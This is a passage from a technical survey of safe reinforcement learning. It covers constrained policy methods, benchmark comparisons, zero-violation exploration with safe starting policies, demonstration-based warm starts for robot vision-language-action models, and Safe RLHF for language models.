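| Spider Lift | Walk forwards | Restricted feet touching the floor | More restricted feet |
| Walker Pathway | Follow a path | Stepping in hazards, falling | Hazards closer together |
| Reacher Reach | Reach a target with an arm | The arm crossing hazards | More hazards |

The cost limit is 25 per episode on every task, although episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps. If each harmful step has a cost of 1, the limit allows one harmful step in eight on the shortest task and one in 80 on the longest.

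The comparison covers plain PPO and seven safe methods: PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, Sauté RL built on PPO, P3O, FOCOPS, PPOCost and CRPO. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not, so it needs no weight.

In the next table, a win means the highest return among the methods with an average final cost below 25. The percentages give the share of the 24 combinations of task and level on which each method's average final cost was below 25.

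| Method | Wins | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PPO with PID | 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% |

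No method was best in every respect. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable, but its returns were often low. On the hardest Point Goal task, its return was 7.0, compared with 56.0 for P3O, which also met the limit.

These counts need careful interpretation. FOCOPS had the highest return on the easiest Point Goal task, but it counts as unsafe because its average cost was 25.1, just above the limit of 25. P3O won the hardest Spider Lift task with a return of only 0.1, while plain PPO, which ignores the cost, earned 15.6. PPO won the easiest Humanoid Height task because its cost happened to stay below the limit.

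The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. In a three-seed test on Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O had returns between 25 and 34 when PPO's clipping range was 0.3. Narrowing the range to 0.1 raised their returns to about 81, well above FOCOPS's 50. Spoor and colleagues likewise found no multiplier rule that was best everywhere.

Sauté RL's poor result probably has a similar cause. With a budget discount of 0.99, a harmful step 500 steps into an episode uses less than 1% as much of the budget as one at the start. Raising the discount to 0.999 cut the cost on Point Goal from 93.6 to 0.2, but the return fell from 34.6 to −0.6.

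Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many seeds a comparison needs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to agree. Many of the small differences reported in this literature are therefore hard to trust.

Learning safely from pixels remains largely unsolved. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on small camera images instead of the usual sensor readings. On five of the eight tasks, even plain PPO learned nothing useful. On the other three, every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with sensor readings, and even less with an external camera. The safety limit was also harder to meet with camera images.

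### The harm before the final policy

For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training on the easiest level. Their measure is

average over training of max(J_C(π) − d, 0) / d

A value of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 12.5 per episode. Policies below the limit count as zero, so they cannot offset those above it.

P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the most violations on every task except Point Circle. This reverses the ranking of P3O and PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe's comparison. One likely reason is that P3O's penalty weight started at 0.01 and grew by 10% at a time, so it needed 49 increases to pass 1. The PID version violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods had noticeable violations.

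On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's final policy had an average cost of 19.3, well within the limit, but over the whole of training its cost exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 per episode. Training lasted 500 million steps, or at least 250,000 episodes, so the total excess was more than 6 million units of cost. If each unit is one step above the speed limit, that is about 26 hours of speeding beyond what the cost limit allows, in 87 days of simulated movement. FOCOPS stayed within the cost limit throughout training on this task, but it barely learned to move.

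Violations during training do no real damage in a simulator, but on a real robot they would rule the method out. Ray and colleagues consider the problem fundamental for standard model-free methods without a replay buffer, which have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Replay can reduce this repetition, but the agent still has to encounter each kind of danger at least once.

### Why an agent without prior knowledge cannot avoid violations

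A small change to the two-route building shows why. Suppose the robot knows that the busy route costs 40 and the other 10, but not which route is busy, and the limit on expected cost is 20. If it takes the left route with probability p, its expected cost is 10 + 30p if the left route is busy and 40 − 30p if the right one is. Meeting the limit requires p to be at most 1/3 in the first case and at least 2/3 in the second, so no algorithm can choose a first policy that is feasible in both.

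*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general: without assumptions about the unknown dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe. The usual assumption is that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy π⁰, whose expected cost c⁰ is below the limit d. The safety margin is d − c⁰.

A larger margin allows more exploration. In the original building, suppose π⁰ always takes the long route, at a cost of 10 under a limit of 25. The robot knows only that the short route has 100 steps, each costing at most 1. Taking it with probability p therefore gives an expected cost of at most 10 + 90p, so the robot can safely try it in one episode out of six. With a limit of 15, it could try it only once in 18 episodes. With a limit of 10, it could never try it, which is why the starting policy has to be *strictly* safe. Under the limit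 of 25, once the robot has learned that the short route costs 40, it can raise p to 0.5.

### Zero violation with a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this idea into an algorithm, OptPess-LP, for problems with finitely many states and actions. The algorithm is model-based, and it inflates the estimated cost of each action according to how rarely it has tried it:

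pessimistic cost = ĉ(s, a) + (1 + H|S|) √(Z/N)

Here ĉ is the average observed cost, N is the number of visits to that state and action at that point in the episode, H is the number of steps per episode, |S| is the number of states and Z is a logarithmic factor. A similar bonus makes rarely tried actions look more rewarding. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the pessimistic total cost of π⁰. If this is at least halfway from c⁰ to d, it runs π⁰ again to collect more data.
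2. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and runs the one with the highest optimistic return.

With d = 25 and c⁰ = 10, the algorithm runs only π⁰ until the pessimistic cost of π⁰ falls below 17.5. With high probability, the true cost of every policy it runs is no higher than its pessimistic cost, so all of them are feasible.

Liu and colleagues measure the price of this caution by the regret, which is the total return lost over K episodes compared with always running the best feasible policy. Leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with K, the regret is at most of order

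H³/(d − c⁰) · √(|S|³|A|K)

where |A| is the number of actions. The loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√K, and halving the margin doubles this bound. The number of episodes spent on π⁰ alone is at most of order H⁴|S|³|A|/(d − c⁰) for margins above 1, and grows with the inverse square of the margin below that. With 100 steps, ten states, two actions and a margin of 15, that is about 13 billion episodes.

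The bound describes a worst case, but the delay also appears in practice. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the starting policy for long stretches. Their algorithm makes the same assumption and keeps the pessimistic costs, but adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. This encourages exploration and reduces the regret bound by a factor of √|S|, which is 10 for a problem with 100 states. With high probability, DOPE also had no violations, and it easily outperformed the earlier algorithms in simulations.

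Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its constraint cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is a Lagrangian method that tightens the limit at first and relaxes it over time. It breaks the actual limit in early episodes, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because episodes under the limit offset episodes over it in the total.

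| What the agent knows | Example | Total violation over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No safe policy, and no pessimism about cost | OptCMDP, an earlier optimistic algorithm | At most of order √K |
| That a strictly safe policy exists, and its cost | OptPess-PrimalDual | Bounded by a constant |
| A strictly safe policy and its cost | OptPess-LP, DOPE | Zero, with high probability |

"Zero" refers to expected cost, so a robot that tries the unknown route in one episode out of six may still incur a cost of 100 in a single episode.

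Most robots also can't use these algorithms, because they need a table of states. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares how much data safe exploration requires. For model-based methods, the number of samples grows with the numbers of states and actions and as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. For LB-SGD, which needs no model but still needs a safe starting point, it grows as 1/ε⁶. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as much data with model-based methods and a million times as much with LB-SGD.

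### What a safe starting policy is worth

A safe starting policy makes zero violation possible in principle, even if it is not good at the task. Always taking the long route earns 6 instead of the best feasible 8, but it leaves the robot a margin of 15 to explore with. A policy that earned 7.9 at a cost of 24.25 would perform better at first but would leave a margin of only 0.75. Liu and colleagues show that the agent need not know the exact cost of π⁰ in advance, as long as the policy is strictly safe.

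Starting from a skilled but unsafe policy does not reliably help. Tomilin and colleagues took policies that plain PPO had trained on the hardest level and continued training them with safe methods. This improved results on Walker Pathway, where training from scratch had made the policies too cautious. It did not help on Point Goal, and on Reacher Reach every method except FOCOPS ended above the limit.

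A safe starting policy is also not enough if the learning algorithm doesn't use the margin between that policy's cost and the limit. Starting from the long route with a multiplier near zero, PPO-Lagrangian would shift the robot towards the short route and begin to correct itself only after exceeding the cost limit. A safe policy, whether from demonstrations or elsewhere, would avoid the early mistakes of an untrained network, but preventing this later overshoot also takes cautious updates or pessimistic cost estimates.

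## Starting from a policy trained on demonstrations

Demonstrations can supply the starting policy that safe exploration needs. A warm start for constrained learning has four steps:

1. **Clone the demonstrations.** Supervised training produces a policy that reproduces the expert's actions.
2. **Measure the clone's cost.** The designer runs the clone in a simulator or under supervision and compares its average cost with the limit.
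3. **Fit the critics.** With the policy held fixed, one critic learns to predict its future reward and another its future cost.
4. **Run constrained learning.** A method such as PPO-Lagrangian then updates the policy, starting from the clone and its critics.

In the two-route building, suppose the expert always takes the long route, at an expected cost of 10 under a limit of 25. A clone that takes the short route by mistake in 5% of episodes has an expected cost of 11.5, which leaves a margin of 13.5 for exploration. Rare accidents are harder to measure, because even if the clone completes 100 episodes without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If one collision costs 1,000, collisions at that rate would alone add 30 to the expected cost, which is above the limit.

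### Clones that are less safe than their experts

Warm starts are now used mainly in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), developers usually pretrain the image and language components on internet data, then fine-tune the model on robot demonstrations by behaviour cloning. One major collection, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot.

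A policy cloned from safe demonstrations can still be unsafe. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports on a VLA trained only on collision-free demonstrations of a robot arm working around obstacles in simulation. It completed the task in 52.1% of episodes but did so without a collision in only 39.0%, so about a quarter of its successes involved a collision. One cause is compounding error. Another is that cloning penalises a given error equally everywhere, although a two-centimetre deviation that is harmless in open space can cause a collision beside a glass.

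A high success rate can hide this problem. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked existing VLAs against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement by a neighbouring object and 15° of tilt for an object in transit. Fifteen policies succeeded on more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful episodes were unsafe. A more capable model was not always safer. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but only 72.0% of its episodes were safe, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. Some of the unsafe behaviour may come from the demonstrations, which were recorded before these limits were set.

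### Critics that do not match the policy

Cloning produces a policy but no critics. If constrained learning starts with random critics, the first policy updates rely on inaccurate estimates. Suppose an untrained cost critic estimates the cost of the short route at 5 and the long route at 12, when the true costs are 40 and 10. The update then makes the short route more likely, and a clone that initially satisfied the cost limit can exceed it before the critic's estimates improve.

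*PIRLNav* (2023) reports that a cloned navigation policy's performance dropped rapidly when it began reinforcement learning with an untrained critic. *PIRLNav* prevented this by keeping the policy fixed and training the critic on the policy's episodes until the critic's error stopped falling. The policy's learning rate then rose gradually from zero between 8 and 12 million steps, while the critic's fell. In safe reinforcement learning, the cost critic also needs this initial training. It adds no new kind of risk, because the policy does not change while the critic trains.

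Fitting the cost critic on recorded data alone is less reliable, because careful experts rarely incur any cost. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, studied policies and critics from offline safe reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings that include rewards and costs. The cost critics predicted almost no cost for recorded actions, while offline training had, by design, raised their estimates for unfamiliar ones. On a task with a cost limit of 20, the policy therefore stayed close to the recorded behaviour. Its cost stayed far below the limit, but it earned a lower return than a policy trained from scratch.

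Their method, Marvel, refits both critics to the fixed policy using the recorded data before the agent acts again. In theory, the critics' initial error shrinks by a factor of γ each iteration, so with γ = 0.99 about 1% of it remains after 460 iterations. A second error remains, and it grows if the policy favours actions that are rare in the data. In practice, the refitted critics were too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it encourages exploration, but unfamiliar actions are also the most likely to carry dangers missing from the data.

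The Lagrange multiplier has to match the starting policy too. If it is too low, even a cautious cloned policy can come to exceed the limit, and if it is too high, the policy stays needlessly cautious. The right value is not known from offline training, so Marvel uses a PID controller to adjust the multiplier quickly during learning.

Researchers disagree about how much critic training is worthwhile before the policy starts to change:

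- *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) attributes the initial drop to the policy and critic changing at the same time and disrupting each other. Updating the critic more often reduced the drop. Adding a cloning term to the policy's objective slowed its early changes.
- *Policy Decorator* (2024) found that training the critic first could destabilise soft actor-critic, whose automatic control of randomness went out of range. Freezing that control during the critic's training did not solve the problem, since three of six runs still failed when it resumed.
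- *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a new critic a warm-up of only 0.5% of the training steps. Letting the critic influence the policy during this period generally improved later performance.

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against pretraining critics on demonstrations. On six simulated manipulation tasks, a pretrained critic did little or no better than a randomly initialized one, and on several it did worse. The pretrained critic had learned the values of the cloned policy, but fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy it is working towards. This result is compatible with the collapse in navigation. The paper's algorithm keeps choosing among the clone's actions and slightly edited versions of them, which probably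 limits the damage from a poor critic. The paper also measures success rather than harm, and a brief drop that barely affects the final success rate could still cause most of the collisions in a training run.

### SafeVLA: constrained training after imitation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained learning to a VLA that had already learned from demonstrations. Their starting model, SPOC, had learned to imitate expert trajectories in simulated houses. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or find an object and then pick it up. The cost counts five types of unsafe event:

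- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces fragile objects near its target.
- **Critical points:** it causes a precariously placed object to fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous, such as a hot stove.

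Each event adds 1 to the cost, regardless of severity. For events that unfold over several steps, such as blind-spot collisions, the cost is assigned to the last step. Training uses PPO-Lagrangian, with a multiplier that starts at 0.001. The cost limit is 20% of the final cost of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the model for reward alone. For finding an object, the limit is about 2.3 per episode.

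The table gives the success rate and average cost per episode after training. The fixed-penalty method multiplies the cost by a constant weight and subtracts it from FLaRe's reward.

| Task | Starting model | FLaRe | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0% / 13.5 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0% / 10.3 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
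| Find and pick up | 14.0% / 14.0 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA's headline 83.58% cost reduction is relative to FLaRe. Compared with the starting model, total cost over the three tasks fell by 73%, and success rose on every task. Starting from demonstrations is not enough, as FLaRe's results show. On the hardest task, FLaRe's training for reward alone more than quadrupled the success rate but also tripled the cost.

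The limit is 20% of FLaRe's cost, so it is loosest where FLaRe is most dangerous. On the hardest task it is about 9, so a policy can cause several unsafe events per episode and still meet the limit. SafeVLA was also less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. Changing the colours in the scene raised its cost on that task to 15.3, higher than the starting model's cost under normal conditions.

The policy also had to encounter danger to learn to avoid it. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to find objects in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9 and its success rate fell to 64.5%. During normal training, the cost usually fell below the limit after about a million steps. These violations occurred in simulation, where they did no damage. The trained policy later avoided obstacles on a physical robot in a pick-up task, but the paper reports no measured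 cost for that test.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its actions as it runs. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training like SafeVLA's treats safety as a soft goal and enforces no boundary when the robot acts. Its safety layer, AEGIS, requires no further training of the model. When *SafeDojo* compared the two on the obstacle tasks, 88% of AEGIS's successes were free of collisions, compared with 83% of SafeVLA's. But AEGIS completed far fewer tasks, so its rate of collision-free success was only 28.5%, below the clone's 39.0%.

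### ShieldVLA: asking whether safety is still possible

A Lagrangian method gives cost the same penalty weight in every state. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies a penalty only in states where the robot is close to losing its ability to stay safe. It relies on a feasibility critic, which predicts how bad the worst future moment will be, whereas an ordinary cost critic predicts the sum of future costs.

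Let m be the current safety margin, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. The critic's target is

(1 − γ) m + γ min(m, Q_s(s′, a′))

where Q_s is the critic's own estimate for the next step. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall. Its current margin is 0.5, but it can no longer stop in time, so the next estimate is −0.2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.005 − 0.198, or about −0.19. The critic therefore learns that the state is infeasible before the robot hits anything. If the next estimate were 2, the target would be 0.5, the current margin.

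If the critic's estimate for the policy's average action in a state is above a threshold, the policy receives an ordinary PPO update for reward, with no safety penalty. Otherwise, the update ignores reward and moves the action in the direction that raises Q_s. This correction grows stronger when the average cost exceeds a budget, much like a Lagrange multiplier, but it applies only in states where the estimate is not above the threshold. The critic keeps learning from a replay buffer as the policy changes, so it does not remain tied to the original clone.

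A separate vision-language model estimates the safety margin from camera images, which don't provide one directly. For an obstacle-avoidance task, it scores each image on proximity, heading, contact, occlusion and room to manoeuvre. A simple statistical model then converts the weighted total of these scores into a margin, using labels that record only whether anything unsafe happened during the episode.

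The next table compares ShieldVLA with SafeVLA after training from the same starting checkpoints. Here, success means reaching the goal without a single violation.

| Benchmark | SafeVLA: success / cost | ShieldVLA: success / cost | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot navigation | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% |
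| Household fetching | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% |
| Robot arm | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13. Their detailed results match the gain in success, but the reduction in cost is about 47% when each benchmark counts equally, or 55% when the costs are added together. Part of the gain in success reflects better safety, because an episode with any violation counts as a failure. ShieldVLA's policies still failed the task or broke a safety rule in about half of all episodes.

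Another test on the TurtleBot kept the same critic but replaced the switching rule with a Lagrangian penalty applied in every state. This gave a cost of 7.8 and a success rate of 33%. Most of the fall in cost from SafeVLA's 14.6 therefore seems to come from the critic and its training signal, while switching between reward and safety accounts for the rise in success.

That training signal is weak in difficult cases. On difficult TurtleBot images from before contact, the vision-language model scored an unsafe image as riskier than a safe one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The critic also learns only about dangers the policy encounters. Tayal and Nambi claim no formal guarantee and tested only in simulation.

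### Practising in a learned simulator

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA are model-free, so the policy must run in an environment while it learns. SafeDojo replaces that environment with a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action. One network detects whether the predicted frames show success, and another estimates the chance of contact with an obstacle. A Lagrangian method then trains the policy on these predictions.

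Starting from the same clone, SafeDojo achieved collision-free success in 53.3% of episodes, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA and 39.9% for PPO trained on reward alone. WMPO, which also trains in a learned video model but does not account for safety, reached 44.9%, so part of SafeDojo's gain may come from training in simulation. When the obstacles were in new positions, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

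The policy can train without new collisions, but the networks had to learn what collisions look like. For each group of four tasks, they were trained on 750 trajectories with collisions and 750 without, all recorded in a conventional simulator. Errors in the video model can also accumulate over a long task. The policy met its cost limit in the model's predictions, but it may not do so on a real robot.

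### The same pattern in language models

Safe RLHF, introduced by Dai and colleagues in 2024, applies the same sequence to chatbots. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model on demonstrations of good answers. They then train a reward model on people's judgements of which answers are more helpful, and a cost model on their judgements of which are more harmful. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, the final stage solves

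maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. PPO updates the language model while a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the price of harm. A further penalty on KL divergence keeps the model close to its starting point. SafeVLA's training procedure drew on this method.

Violations during training matter less here than in robotics, because the harmful answers don't have to reach anyone. The accuracy of the cost model matters more, because the model defines harm rather than just predicting it. The limit applies to the average cost, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one.

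Several successors change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. That paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to models that also process images.

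### Keeping a conservative policy in reserve

In SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo, training overwrites the starting policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep it as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a conservative prior policy, which can come from recorded data or a simulator. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + γ^t Q_c(s, a) < d

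where Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the new policy's action and then following the prior. If the check fails, the prior acts instead. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 8, the agent may take an action whose discounted future cost is at most 15, since the total would be 23. If the estimate were 18, the prior would take over.

SOOPER is model-based. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, and raises the estimated cost where their predictions disagree. It also uses these networks to train the new policy in simulated episodes. Each episode ends when the prior would have to take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior would collect from there. The new policy therefore gets more reward by avoiding a takeover if it can safely do better than the prior.

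Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The average shortfall in return also tends to zero as training continues. Unlike OptPess-LP and DOPE, which need a table of states, SOOPER works with continuous states. The proof requires the prior policy to be safe under all dynamics that fit the initial data. It also assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the model's uncertainty bounds always contain the true dynamics, which neural networks only approximately satisfy.

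An ordinary clone may not meet the requirement on the prior. SOOPER switches to the prior after the new policy has taken the agent to an unusual state, where demonstrations are sparse and a clone is least reliable. An acceptable average cost from the usual starting states does not show that the clone can recover from such states. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with priors trained specifically to be cautious.

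SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks where the prior had learned under different dynamics, and on a navigation task where the prior came from two million recorded transitions. It also trained directly on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car's average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and its final return was roughly twice that of the prior.

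## Demonstrations and expert intervention during learning

A warm start uses demonstrations once, and later training may erase what the cloned policy learned from them. An expert can also influence the policy throughout learning, either through recordings that affect every update or by taking control when the agent is about to do something dangerous. Both assume that a cost function or a supervisor can already identify harm; inferring unknown constraints from demonstrations is a separate problem.

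### Staying near an expert who may be unsafe

The simplest way to keep using an expert is to reward the policy for resembling them. If the expert breaks the cost limit, this reward works against the constraint. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, address this with SPACE, an extension of PCPO. Each update has three steps:

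1. Improve the return within a trust region, ignoring both the cost and the expert.
2. If the result is further than h from the expert's policy, move to the closest policy within that distance.
3. If the predicted cost is above the limit, move to the closest policy that meets it.

The distance in step 2 is the discounted total KL divergence between the two policies over the states the agent visits.

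In the two-route building, suppose the expert takes the short route 90% of the time (p = 0.9), which has an expected cost of 37 when the limit is 25. With h = 0.1, the region around the expert contains only policies with p above about 0.74, all of which exceed the limit. If the robot starts at p = 0.2, step 1 might move it to 0.3, step 2 to 0.74 and step 3 back to 0.5. Because the cost projection comes last, the unsafe expert can pull the robot up to the limit but not past it, as long as the predicted cost is accurate. For a neural network, such a large move would make that prediction unreliable.

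Steps 2 and 3 conflict when no policy near the expert is feasible. SPACE therefore starts with a small h and increases it whenever the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower return than the one before. The increase is

v (J_C(π) − d)²

where v is a constant. If the robot's cost has just risen to 37, the excess is 12, and v = 0.003 raises h from 0.1 to 0.53. The region then extends down to p = 0.49, which is feasible. Had the cost risen only to 28, h would have grown by just 0.03. The rule never reduces h, so the expert's hold on the policy can only loosen.

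Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the region reach the edge of the feasible set, but they do not prove that the region will ever contain the best policy. Their convergence proof also assumes that the feasible set is convex in the network's parameters, which is rarely true.

SPACE was tested on Gather, Circle, two traffic simulations and a racing game that allowed at most five uses of the brakes. Across these tasks, it had about a tenth as many violations and 40% more reward than the competing methods, which included versions of CPO and PCPO with a fixed or fading reward for imitation. It was the only method to meet the limit on every task. In the racing game, where the expert policy came from a person's mediocre driving, the agent first moved towards that policy and later away from it. On Circle, adjusting h gave 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

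An unsafe expert with a high reward sped up early learning, while a very cautious expert helped more later on. The main comparison omits the obvious alternative, a warm start. Yang and colleagues argue that the expert's network may be unavailable or have a different structure, but a designer could still train a new network to copy the expert's actions. The results therefore don't show that guiding the agent towards the expert throughout training is better than starting from such a copy.

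### One expert for reward, another for safety

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, use two sets of demonstrations. A reward expert pursues the task with little regard for cost, and a safe expert puts the constraint first. For each state s, the method calculates Δ_r and Δ_s, the root-mean-square distances from s to the states in each set. It then combines them into a constraint reward:

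CoR(s) = w_r / (w_r + w_s), where w = (1 + Δ/α)^(−(α+1)/2)

The experiments use a sensitivity α of 3. If the agent's state is 3 away from the reward expert's states and 6 away from the safe expert's, the weights are 1/4 and 1/9, so the constraint reward is about 0.69. Swapping the distances gives 0.31.

Δ is a crude measure of resemblance because it averages squared distances over a whole set, so it depends on the set only through its mean and spread. An agent can therefore score highly without being near any state the expert visited.

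The constraint reward enters both the objective and the limit. If J_CoR(π) is its expected discounted total, the problem becomes

maximise J(π) + λ_r J_CoR(π) subject to J_C(π) + λ_c J_CoR(π) ≤ d

Here λ_r = 0.1 and λ_c = 0.01 are fixed weights, not Lagrange multipliers that adapt to violations. λ_r draws the agent towards the reward expert, and λ_c tightens the limit as the agent gets closer. On a navigation task with a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, an average constraint reward of 0.5 reduces the limit by 5, so the agent in effect trains with a limit of 20.

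The next table gives driving results in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic. The score is the reward minus five times the cost. OffTRC and SDAC are trust-region methods that, unlike CPO, can account for the spread of costs as well as their average.

| Driver | Score | Violations per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward expert | 564 | 25.6 | 97% |
| Safe expert | 780 | 9.1 | 62% |
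| Human | 924 | 0 | 100% |
| OffTRC | 613 | 23.3 | 94% |
| OffTRC with Safe CoR | 794 | 8.9 | 93% |
| CPO | 683 | 16.0 | 94% |
| CPO with Safe CoR | 711 | 13.7 | 98% |
| SDAC | 639 | 22.4 | 17% |
| SDAC with Safe CoR | 633 | 21.9 | 2% |

With OffTRC, Safe CoR combined the reward expert's success rate with the safe expert's low number of violations. It barely helped SDAC, which had hardly learned the task. On a Safety Gym navigation task, it reduced violations during training by 7% to 29% for five algorithms, but even the best of them still had about 22,000 violations. When Kwon and colleagues transferred policies from a simulator to a wheeled robot, Safe CoR cut CPO's average cost from 36.2 to 12.6 and SDAC's from 112.5 to 58.1, which was still well above the limit of 25.

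Some of the improvement in safety probably comes from the tighter limit. On the navigation task, adding the constraint reward only to the cost lowered SDAC's cost from 24.5 to 22.4, while adding it only to the reward raised the cost to 27.2. A tighter limit would not explain why the return increased in both cases, so the demonstrations seem to help. Testing SDAC alone with a limit of 20 would have separated the two effects. Both experts were themselves trained by reinforcement learning, so producing the demonstrations also involved constraint violations.

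### Good and bad episodes

An agent can also generate its own demonstrations. SIM, the algorithm in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023), labels each episode after it ends. An episode is good if its return reaches a threshold R_G and its cost is within the limit, and bad if its return is below a lower threshold R_B or its cost is above the limit. SIM needs only each episode's total return and cost, not a cost critic.

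SIM trains a classifier to estimate K(s, a), the probability that a state-action pair comes from the bad set instead of from the good set or the current policy. The policy then learns by PPO, with the reward

log( (1 − K(s, a)) / K(s, a) )

A pair with K = 0.1 earns about 2.2, and one with K = 0.9 earns −2.2. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would reward the agent for resembling the bad set.)

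One of the paper's theorems supports removing bad episodes, meaning those with both a below-average return and an excessive cost. If a feasible policy sometimes produces such episodes, a policy that avoids them and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged is also feasible and has at least as high a return. In the paper's example with four trajectories, dropping the bad one raises the average return from 3.5 to 3.6. Avoiding bad episodes without imitating good ones does not guarantee that the return will be at least as high.

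Labelling whole episodes in effect replaces the limit on average cost with a stricter limit on every episode. If each route's cost were fixed, this would cut the best return in the two-route building from 8 to 6.

Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on six navigation tasks with a cost limit of 18. They first trained an initial policy with PPO-Lagrangian at a looser limit of 28, so that it would produce more high-reward episodes and more unsafe ones. SIM met the limit on all six tasks and had the highest return of the safe methods, which included CPO, FOCOPS and CUP. It also outperformed PPO-Lagrangian when it started from a less-trained policy. However, the initial training took 10 to 30 million steps under the looser limit. SIM also needs to find some feasible episodes, which may be impossible when the limit is very strict.

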